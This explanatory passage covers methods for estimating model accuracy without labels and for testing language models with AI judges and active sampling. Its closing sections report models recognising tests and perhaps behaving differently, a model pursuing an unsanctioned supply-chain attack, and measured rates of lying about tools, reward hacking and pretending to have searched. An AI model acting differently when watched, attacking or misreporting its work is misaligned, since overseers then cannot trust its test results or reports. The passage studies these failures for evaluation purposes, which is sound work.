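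Garg and colleagues analysed a simple case that helps explain when the totals keep matching. Suppose a classifier adds up points from two signs, one reliable and one unreliable. The reliable sign gives between 0 and 4 points towards the right answer, evenly spread. The unreliable sign gives 1 point, which goes towards the right answer on 90% of old inputs and the wrong one on 10%. Whenever the unreliable sign is right, the classifier is right too. When that sign is wrong, the points in favour of the right answer add up to between −1 and 3, so the classifier is wrong a quarter of the time.

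The classifier's confidence depends on how far the total is from zero. With a threshold of 0.5 points, a quarter of the misled inputs count as low-confidence, and none of the others do. Errors and low-confidence inputs therefore each make up 2.5% of the old data. If the unreliable sign misleads the classifier on 60% of new inputs, both rise to 15%, so the predicted error rate is exactly right.

The prediction fails if the reliable sign also becomes weaker. If that sign never gives more than 1.2 points in the new data, the classifier is wrong on 83% of misled inputs, but only 58% of them fall below the threshold. The predicted error rate is therefore 35%, while the true rate is 50%.

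Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many kinds of shift, including some from BREEDS, a set of tests that group ImageNet's classes into broader ones. For example, a network might be trained to recognize dogs using some breeds, then tested on either altered pictures of the same breeds or breeds that weren't in its training data. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The results for thresholded confidence are from the version that uses entropy as the score.

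| Images and shift | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

Thresholding was better in every row, but its error still reached 18 points. New kinds of input should also worry the hospital most, because its patients may have a type of tumour missing from the provider's data.

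### Agreement between networks

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) predict accuracy from how often networks agree with each other. Earlier researchers had plotted many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data and noticed that the points often lie close to a straight line. A tester who knew the line could estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data, but finding the line seemed to require labels for the new data.

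Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows nearly the same line as accuracy does, and agreement can be measured without labels. The points fit a straight line best after a probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2.

1. Collect at least three networks trained for the same task.
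2. For every pair, measure the share of old inputs on which both give the same answer, and do the same for new inputs.
3. Transform these shares and fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b.
4. If the points lie close to the line, calculate the new accuracy from Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, an old accuracy of 94.4% becomes 1.59 after the transformation. The line then gives 0.8 × 1.59 − 0.3 = 0.97, which converts back to a predicted new accuracy of about 83%. A refined version also uses the model's agreement with each of the other networks.

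On eight shifts where the line held, the refined version's average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points, and above 2.1 only once. Where the line didn't hold, the error was about 5 points. One such case was a set of cancer tissue images, on which networks with the same accuracy on the old data had very different accuracies. Thresholded confidence did worse there, with an error of 11.9 points. A tester could have seen from the agreement line's poor fit that the prediction based on it shouldn't be trusted.

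The hospital has only one network, but the provider could use checkpoints saved during a single training run. Using such checkpoints gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests. The method doesn't work for every type of model, because agreement and accuracy followed different lines for random forests and other models that are not neural networks.

A straight line also doesn't guarantee that the accuracy estimate is correct. If doctors changed the criteria for calling a growth malignant, the right answer would change for some scans, but the networks' predictions, and therefore their agreement, would stay the same.

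### A substitute for the missing oracle

Another approach is to write an automatic oracle that judges each answer, then count the answers it rejects. Guerriero's *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (2020) describes such an oracle surrogate, which uses three kinds of rule and treats any violation as a failure.

Experts supply the first kind of rule, such as that a self-driving car must not be moving while its proximity alarm is on. A program learns the second kind from patterns in the training data, such as which pixel values go with which answers. The third kind concerns the model's behaviour. In Guerriero's experiment, a second classifier learned which patterns of output probabilities tend to accompany mistakes.

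The experiment used a network that read handwritten digits with about 96% accuracy. The surrogate's estimates averaged about 92%. A majority vote of three networks gave estimates of over 98%, because it counted the networks' shared mistakes as correct. Guerriero prefers the surrogate because underestimating accuracy is safer than overestimating it. But the expert rules in this experiment relied on knowing whether each digit was below 5, which reveals part of the right answer, and the hospital would have no such information.

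A surrogate's accuracy estimate depends on how many failures it misses and how many correct answers it rejects. Suppose a model fails on 40 of 1,000 inputs, and the surrogate catches 28 of these failures but also rejects 48 correct answers. It counts 76 failures and estimates accuracy at 92.4% instead of the true 96%. If it had caught only 20 failures and rejected 20 correct answers, the estimate would have been exactly right, although half of its rejections were wrong. A good estimate on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate will work on another, where the two kinds of error may not cancel out.

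In *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023) tested a more developed version on twelve image classifiers. The rules, which they call likely invariants, are properties that correct answers should normally have. The surrogate estimated accuracy about as well as two rival oracles and was more stable across networks and datasets. Adding more invariants caught more failures but also caused more false alarms. Expert rules about the inputs helped when the mix of classes changed, because they do not depend on the training data.

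### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that without assumptions about the model or how the data has shifted, no method can use old labelled data and new unlabelled data to determine a model's accuracy on the new data. Two situations can produce identical unlabelled inputs but different right answers, and a method that has only the inputs from the new data must give the same accuracy estimate for both.

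Suppose half of the hospital's old scans were malignant, and a dark patch appeared on 90% of the malignant scans and 30% of the benign ones. The model labels scans with a patch malignant and the rest benign, so its accuracy on the old scans was 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 80%. Of the old scans with a patch, 75% were malignant, and of those without one, 87.5% were benign. Now only 36% of new scans show a patch.

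Under covariate shift, 75% of scans with a patch are still malignant and 87.5% of scans without one are still benign, so the model's accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%. Under label shift, the share of malignant tumours changes, but a patch still appears on 90% of malignant scans and 30% of benign ones. If only 10% of the new scans are malignant, a patch will appear on 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 36% of them, and accuracy is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 72%. The unlabelled scans fit both explanations equally well, but the two accuracies differ by 11 points.

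Theorists have not found a way around this. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that, without some new labels, a tester generally can't even estimate how well any single classifier could fit both the old and the new labels.

The same ambiguity arises when the data is faulty. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. In one experiment, customers actually became less active. In another, a fault in combining two data tables recorded zero activity for half of the customers, many of whom were still active. The researchers compared reweighting with optimal transport, which here matches new inputs to old ones and assumes that the right answers have not changed. The table gives each method's error in estimating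 the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and runs from 0 to 1.

| What happened | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty records made customers look inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the cause it assumed. For the other cause, and when both causes occurred together, it did worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend finding out what changed, for example from records of how the system assembled its data, and then reproducing that change in old labelled data.

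Every method discussed so far depends on something staying the same.

| Method | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Confidence bins | The model's accuracy at each level of confidence |
| Reweighting by cluster | The model's accuracy within each cluster, with old labels for every cluster |
| Thresholded confidence | The match between the share of errors and the share of inputs below the threshold |
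| Agreement between networks | The match between the line for agreement and the line for accuracy |
| Oracle surrogate | The balance between missed failures and false alarms |

### How large the errors are now

Recent methods have reduced the average error, but none is best on every dataset. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared their method, FRAP, with seven older methods, two of them in two versions each, on 18 groups of test sets. FRAP combines the tested model's predictions with those of a general-purpose image model and measures how closely the tested model agrees with the combination. It then applies a threshold, as Garg and colleagues did.

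One of the strongest older methods, another form of optimal transport, compares the model's answers on the new data with the mix of right answers in the old data. If half of the old scans were malignant and the model calls only 30% of the new ones malignant, at least 20% of its new answers must be wrong, provided that half of the new scans are malignant too. The table shows the average errors in percentage points.

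| Test images | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Optimal transport with a threshold | FRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.0 | 10.3 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, artificial damage | 21.3 | 19.5 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Satellite photographs | 4.0 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| Average of all 18 groups | 12.3 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

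FRAP had the lowest average error but was best on only six of the 18 groups. On digits, plain average confidence beat all the newer methods in the table. Without new labels, a tester cannot know which row their data will resemble.

In the 2026 comparison, thresholded confidence was off by 12.0 points on natural shifts from CIFAR-10, compared with about 3 in Garg and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the 2026 comparison included networks saved at different stages of training, and Baek and colleagues had found that thresholded confidence is inaccurate for networks that perform poorly.

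The outside model may also contribute less than FRAP's design suggests. When the researchers replaced it with random predictions, FRAP's average error rose only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, which was still slightly lower than the error of thresholded confidence. For medical scans, an outside model trained on everyday photographs might not be much more useful than random predictions.

A tester can also match an average error of 6.5 points by labeling about 38 randomly chosen inputs, even in the worst case, where the model is right half the time. Label-free prediction is therefore most useful when the tester can't get even a few dozen labels, has to wait months for them, or needs an estimate every day.

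A method can predict accuracy much better if it can learn from many past shifts. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 30,000 artificially shifted sets of examples with known answers. The network predicts a model's accuracy from measures of how far new data are from the model's training data. On models not used in its training, its average error was 3.7 points for turning questions into database queries and 3.8 for classifying images, compared with 17.7 and 17.5 for thresholded confidence. The error was 4.7 points for five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, for which the method had access only to the text they produced.

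These results depend on real shifts resembling the artificial ones. The training sets came from a collection of 3.4 million database questions and 2.5 million images, most of which AI models could easily generate or alter. A similar collection of medical scans would be much harder to make, because nobody can confirm the diagnosis for an artificial scan.

### When overall accuracy looks right

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note that hospitals set up MRI machines differently, so it is often unclear whether a model remains valid at a new site. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately because a single temperature can't correct both overconfidence in one class and underconfidence in another. Networks trained mostly on benign scans, for example, tend to be overconfident when they predict "benign" and underconfident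 when they predict "malignant".

MOVAL was tested on two sets of small photographs with classes of very uneven size and on images of skin lesions from seven outside collections. Its estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. The average errors were much larger for sensitivity (15.8 points) and for precision, the share of positive answers that are right (24.1 points). One of the photograph sets had 100 classes, which makes these measures harder to estimate. On the set with ten classes, the error for sensitivity was 9.5 points.

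Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure when one class is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans are malignant and the model detects 40 of them. If it later detects only 20, accuracy falls by two points, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. A hospital that relied on MOVAL's accuracy estimate might not notice. MOVAL also combines three estimators, and the researchers chose different combinations for different tasks and measures, so a tester would not know in advance which combination to use for a new task.

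Uneven classes also cause problems for methods based on how a model's answers are distributed. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve measures that need no new labels. Those that combined confidence with dispersity (how evenly the answers are spread across the classes) usually tracked accuracy best. If the classes are equally common, a model that confidently gives the same answer to everything has probably failed. But if 95% of a clinic's scans are benign, a good model will answer "benign" almost every time. Deng and colleagues found that the combined measures still worked when classes were moderately uneven but had problems when they were severely uneven.

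Similar methods are being applied to data other than photographs and text. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) used optimal transport to estimate a radar detector's error rate, and most estimates were within ten percentage points of the true rate. This accuracy may be enough to notice that a detector has stopped working, but not to choose between two good ones.

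### Keeping a test set up to date

Any of these predictions can fail without warning, so a tester needs some new labels to check them. The hospital could follow a four-step routine.

1. Monitor the scans, the confidence scores and the mix of answers for changes, and check whether equipment, software or record-keeping has changed.
2. Predict current accuracy from the confidence bins and the latest unlabelled scans.
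3. Label a small random sample of recent scans, whether or not the monitoring has found a change.
4. Compare the results with the prediction, then add the new labels to the test set and delete old ones that no longer fit.

Monitoring a model's inputs is not enough to tell whether its accuracy has changed. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, changes in the inputs may not affect performance. Performance can also change when the inputs do not, for example because the right answers have changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model can then remain confident in answers that have become wrong, and that checking calibration requires new labels from time to time.

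In the earlier example, the hospital predicted an accuracy of 78.5%, but the true accuracy was 73.5%. Suppose it labels 200 random scans, of which 100 fall in the top bin, 60 in the middle and 40 in the bottom, and the model gets 85, 42 and 20 right. That is 147 out of 200 overall, or 73.5%. The sampling error is about three points, so the five-point gap could be chance. The top bin provides much stronger evidence of a real drop, because if its accuracy were still 95%, the chance of 15 or more mistakes in 100 scans would be less than one in a thousand. The hospital should therefore compare the results bin by bin as well as overall.

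The check sample can also correct the prediction. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes prediction-powered inference, which uses labelled data to remove bias from estimates based on unlabelled data. The simplest version is

corrected accuracy = predicted accuracy on all new inputs + (actual accuracy − predicted accuracy on the check sample)

Suppose the sample includes too many easy scans, so that its predicted accuracy is 80%, and its actual accuracy is 75%. Subtracting this five-point gap from the 78.5% predicted for all the new scans gives a corrected estimate of 73.5%. The correction doesn't save many labels here, because confidence only weakly predicts which answers are right. With 200 labels, the standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 3.1 for the sample's plain accuracy. The main benefit is that errors in the predicted accuracy no longer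 bias the estimate.

The hospital should then replace the old labels in the top bin with the new ones, which lowers that bin's accuracy to 0.85. The old and new results agree in the other two bins, so it can keep both sets of labels there and get more precise figures. It should keep choosing the check sample at random, even if it also labels other scans to find failures, because a sample chosen from low-confidence scans would have missed the change in the top bin.

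## Testing language models that give open-ended answers

Suppose the hospital is also considering a language model that turns radiologists' reports into letters for patients. A scan is labelled either malignant or benign, but a doctor could word a good letter in thousands of ways. "Your scan shows no sign of cancer" and "We found nothing that looks like cancer" are equally good. The tester therefore can't tell from one good letter whether a different letter is acceptable. A letter can also be partly right, for example if it describes the tumour correctly but leaves out the follow-up appointment. The tester might count a letter as correct only if a doctor would send it unchanged.

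### Five kinds of oracle

When a language model writes code, the tester can run the code against a set of tests. The tests are a partial oracle, because they cover only a few inputs. A program that reverses a list instead of sorting it will pass a test that checks whether [2, 1] becomes [1, 2]. Tests can also reject a correct program, for example if they require results in one order when the task allowed any order.

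A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the statement it proves follows from the assumptions, but that statement may not express what its author meant. For example, someone might ask for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, but forget to require that the list contain the original items. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement.

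Comparing an answer with a stored reference works well if the answer is a number or a multiple-choice option, but badly if it is open-ended text, such as a letter to a patient. Requiring the same words would reject good paraphrases, while counting shared words would give a high score to "Your scan shows a sign of cancer" when the reference is "Your scan shows no sign of cancer".

Doctors could grade the letters, but doctors are expensive and don't always agree. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate models' answers to executive decision tasks, acknowledges that another panel would produce different numbers. If the original experts were no longer available, adding a newer model would mean repeating the whole study.

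The cheapest oracle for letters is a second language model used as a judge. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes an output and its context and returns a verdict. The judge can grade all 10,000 of the hospital's letters, but its verdicts may depend on things unrelated to quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models as judges and measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 and an effect of at most 0.04 from the order of the answers. Three of the judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

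Removing one of these preferences can make a judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between the length of summaries and the quality scores people gave them. Correcting the judge for length reduced the share of the best summaries it identified from 52% to 43%.

A judge's scores can also depend on how many traits it scores at once. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) checked judges against 65 transcripts that people had scored from 1 to 10 for signs that a model knew it was being tested. Judges that scored this trait as one of forty in a single call gave it scores about one point too low on average. When Claude Opus 5 scored only this trait, the correlation between its scores and the human ones rose from 0.76 to 0.82.

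### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Suppose the judge accepts 69% of the hospital's letters. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it accepts 90% of the letters a doctor would send. Its specificity is 80%, meaning that it rejects 80% of those a doctor would not send. If θ is the true share of good letters, the judge's pass rate p comes from good letters it accepts and bad letters it wrongly accepts:

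p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Here that is 0.69 = 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.2 + 0.7θ, so θ = 0.70. The general solution is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model judges:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction is only one point here because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. It wrongly rejects 7% of all letters and wrongly accepts 6%. The same judge would pass 86.5% of a model's letters if 95% of them were good, and 48% if 40% were good.

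Doctors also have to grade some letters to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and they should do so without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked whether products recommended by language models existed in a catalogue, notes that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which biased people's answers towards it.

In the same study, the correction failed for one film catalogue, where the specificity estimate depended on only three labelled titles and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one. If sensitivity were 0.6 and specificity 0.5, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate would change the corrected rate by ten points.

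*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends giving a confidence interval with the corrected figure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to calculate it. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new plausible values for sensitivity and specificity, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The calculation assumes that the judge was equally reliable across all 65,704 pairs it judged.

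A judge's sensitivity and specificity may differ between models, so values measured once may not hold for every new model. Suppose a yes-or-no test has 100 questions and the judge's own answers, 80 of which are right, serve as the answer key. Model A is right on the same 80 questions and five more, and model B is right on the same 80 and fifteen more, so their true accuracies are 85% and 95%. The judge also marks each model's wrong answers correct, because they match its own. Model A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95% and model B scores 80 + 5 = 85%, which reverses their order.

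In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that this reversal happens whenever such a judge evaluates models that are right on every question the judge gets right. In a less extreme experiment, they used Llama-3 70B's answers as the answer key to rank ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Although the judge was 79% accurate, the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

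### Prediction-powered inference

The prediction-powered correction that the hospital could use for new scans also works with a judge's verdicts. If doctors grade a random sample of the model's own outputs, the tester doesn't need to assume anything about the judge. Let s be 1 if a doctor would send a letter and 0 otherwise, and let j be 1 if the judge accepts it. The average of s can be split into two parts:

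average of s = average of j + average of (s − j)

The judge can supply the first part for thousands of letters at little cost. The second is the judge's average error, which the tester estimates from the letters that doctors have graded. With N letters that only the judge has graded and n that doctors have graded too, the prediction-powered estimate is

θ̂ = (judge's pass rate on the N letters) + (doctors' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the n letters)

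If the judge accepts 69% of 10,000 letters, and on another 200 the doctors accept 146 and the judge accepts 142, the estimate is 0.69 + (0.73 − 0.71) = 71%. It is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the judge's expected pass rate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Its variance is

Var(j)/N + Var(s − j)/n

With thousands of ungraded letters, the first term is tiny. The second is small if the judge rarely disagrees with the doctors. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity disagrees with them on 13% of letters, and Var(s − j) is about 0.13, compared with 0.21 for Var(s). With 200 graded letters, the standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 3.2 for the doctors' pass rate alone.

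A bad judge can make this estimate less precise than the doctors' grades alone. A refined version avoids that by taking a weighted average of the two, with weight λ on the prediction-powered estimate. The best weight depends on how strongly s and j vary together:

λ = Cov(s, j) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(j))

In the example, λ is 0.67 and the standard error falls to 2.4 points. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the doctors', λ would be zero and the tester would ignore the judge.

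The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise with the same 200 grades. Its standard error would be 3.4 points, slightly more than without a judge, because it uses the graded letters only to measure the judge's reliability, not to estimate the share of good letters directly. It is more useful when the graded examples aren't a random sample of the outputs being tested, for example because they came from another model, but then the tester has to assume that the judge is equally reliable on both sets.

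### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any such method could save. They proved that no unbiased estimate using the same random samples has a lower variance than the weighted version above. Compared with using the human grades alone, it multiplies the value of each grade by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the letter example, ρ² is 0.48, so each grade is worth up to 1.9 ordinary ones. More verdicts from the judge can't raise that limit.

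Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers are right. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human grades needed.

Counting mistakes helps explain the limit. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge accepts 20 of the wrong answers, it rejects the other 80, and its remaining 80 mistakes must be rejections of correct answers. Half of the 160 answers it rejects are therefore correct. If the judge made more mistakes than the model, more than half of the answers it rejected would be correct.

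Even the best arrangement of the judge's 100 mistakes doesn't help much. Suppose the judge rejects all 100 bad answers along with 100 good ones. The tester then knows that every accepted answer is good, but the 200 rejected ones still have the maximum variance of 0.25. Averaged over all 1,000 answers, the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so each human grade is worth 1.8 grades used without the judge.

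A judge can agree with people very often without reducing the number of human grades the tester needs. If 90% of a model's answers are good, a judge that accepts 90% of answers at random will agree with people on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, and its pass rate will be correct on average. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two in nearly every case. When judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, the only exception was Llama-2 7B, which was much weaker than its judges. Letting judges give probabilities increased the gain somewhat, but it was still below a factor of two when Llama-3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem applies to models of any strength.

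The limit no longer holds if judging is easier than the task. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, each human grade could be as informative as up to eight grades used without the judge. A judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model raises the limit to 2/ε. Checking that a letter mentions every finding in a report may well be easier than writing the letter. Explicit checks like this are one way to make judging easier, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* reviews judges that use them. The limit also doesn't apply when a strong model judges a much weaker one.

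The theorem assumes that testers choose the graded answers at random. Choosing them more cleverly could further reduce the number needed, but Dorner and colleagues found that, for the strongest models, adding a judge to ordinary stratified sampling rarely reduced it by more than another factor of two.

### Choosing which answers to grade

Active testing picks inputs whose labels should reveal the most about a model's overall performance, then corrects for the unequal chances of selection. In 2021, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues proposed the version that most later work builds on. A second model, called the surrogate, estimates how likely each possible label is. The tester uses these probabilities to predict the tested model's loss on each input, and selects inputs with probability proportional to the predicted loss. The tester is therefore likely to select an input on which the two models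 disagree strongly.

After M selections from N inputs, the estimate is the average of the observed losses, each multiplied by a weight:

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1)

Here qₘ is the tester's probability of selecting the m-th input from those remaining. If every remaining input had the same chance, the weight would be 1. With 10,000 inputs and 200 labels, the first input selected gets a weight of 0.26 if it was four times as likely as average to be selected, and 3.94 if it was a quarter as likely.

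The original method retrained the surrogate as labels arrived, which takes too much computation for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and left it unchanged. They also showed that the surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model, and that the tester could choose inputs without first running the tested model on all of them.

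In experiments with Llama-2 models on four text-classification tasks, the squared error of the estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random selection, with a median reduction of 32%. Getting that median reduction with random selection would take about 47% more labels. Berrada and colleagues estimated a loss based on the models' probabilities, though, so the reduction could be different for plain accuracy.

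Their method failed when Llama-2 70B served as the surrogate for itself on a set of film reviews. Of the 45 reviews with the largest losses, 75% had wrong labels. The surrogate had predicted low losses for these reviews, which gave them little chance of selection, so any that the tester did select had a very large weight. DeepEST's estimates jump for the same reason when it selects an input that the model got wrong with high confidence. Removing the reviews with large losses solved the problem, but a tester who has to pay for each label can't inspect them all in advance.

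All of these tasks had a short list of possible answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a straightforward extension to generated text did no better than random selection. One cause was that the surrogate seemed uncertain whenever an answer could be worded in several ways. Measuring uncertainty about meaning instead of wording didn't help either, because inputs that the surrogate wrongly scored as easy still received huge weights.

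They therefore replaced the individual weights with strata:

1. A small surrogate model answers every question ten times.
2. The program groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If seven answers agree, two others agree and one stands alone, the entropy is 1.16 bits.
3. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest form four strata from low to high entropy.
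4. Strata in which the surrogate is less consistent get somewhat more labels for their size.
5. The tester labels random questions from each stratum and weights the results by stratum size.

To reach the same precision as random selection, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels on four benchmarks, or 23% fewer on average. In a separate comparison of ways to divide the labels, its mean squared error was 84% of random selection's, compared with 91% for proportional allocation. At one budget, it beat the theoretically best division, which can only happen by chance, so small differences between the methods mean little. The benchmarks had answers that a program could extract and check. Liu, Liu and colleagues say extending the method to truly open-ended answers remains difficult, because grading errors can hide errors in the estimate.

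Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used human graders instead of automatic checks in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They studied three sets of human preferences between chatbots' answers, and 19 systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. They sorted the answers into ten strata by automatic score, graded the same proportion of each, and tested whether anything more complicated was worthwhile. Adding the best fixed prediction-powered correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5.3% in the main experiments, because the strata already captured most of the information in the scores.

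Using early human grades to choose which answers people grade next produced mixed results. One such method improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 systems, but for only one of eight configurations of the preference data. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted average of the human grades. The hospital could use the same method for its letters as for its scans, with the judge's score in place of the classifier's confidence.

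### When models recognise a test

Even a precise estimate of benchmark performance may be a poor guide to real use. Benchmark questions are usually short and complete, but people write long, vague messages, change the subject and refer to earlier replies. Safety tests often focus on requests that developers expect to cause trouble, so they have the same limitation as other failure searches.

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. Neither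 model attempted sabotage spontaneously, but UK AISI said it couldn't rule out that recognising the test had changed their behaviour.

Test recognition also makes it hard to compare models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), UK AISI examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). Suppose a tester tried a similar scenario on a newer model, and the newer model attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that it was being tested. Its lower attack rate could mean that it behaves better, recognises tests better, or both.

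Testers can try to make the test harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues built a simulated workplace for coding assistants at an AI company. The models they tested couldn't reliably tell its transcripts from real ones.

### Replaying real conversations

A company that already has users can build tests from their real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compared how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred. They analysed about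 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

Replaying conversations made the tests much harder to recognise. The table shows results for GPT-5.2, as percentages of transcripts. Scheming tests check whether a model covertly pursues its own goals, and reward-hacking tests check whether it exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

| Sign of recognition | Real use | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
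|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| The model reasons about how people oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The separate copy relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". A model may recognise a test when asked but not notice it unprompted. In the reward-hacking tests, the copy recognised every transcript as a test, but the tested model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them.

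Williams and colleagues then replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.2 to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
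| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The method correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The observed rate was 21 times the predicted rate. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

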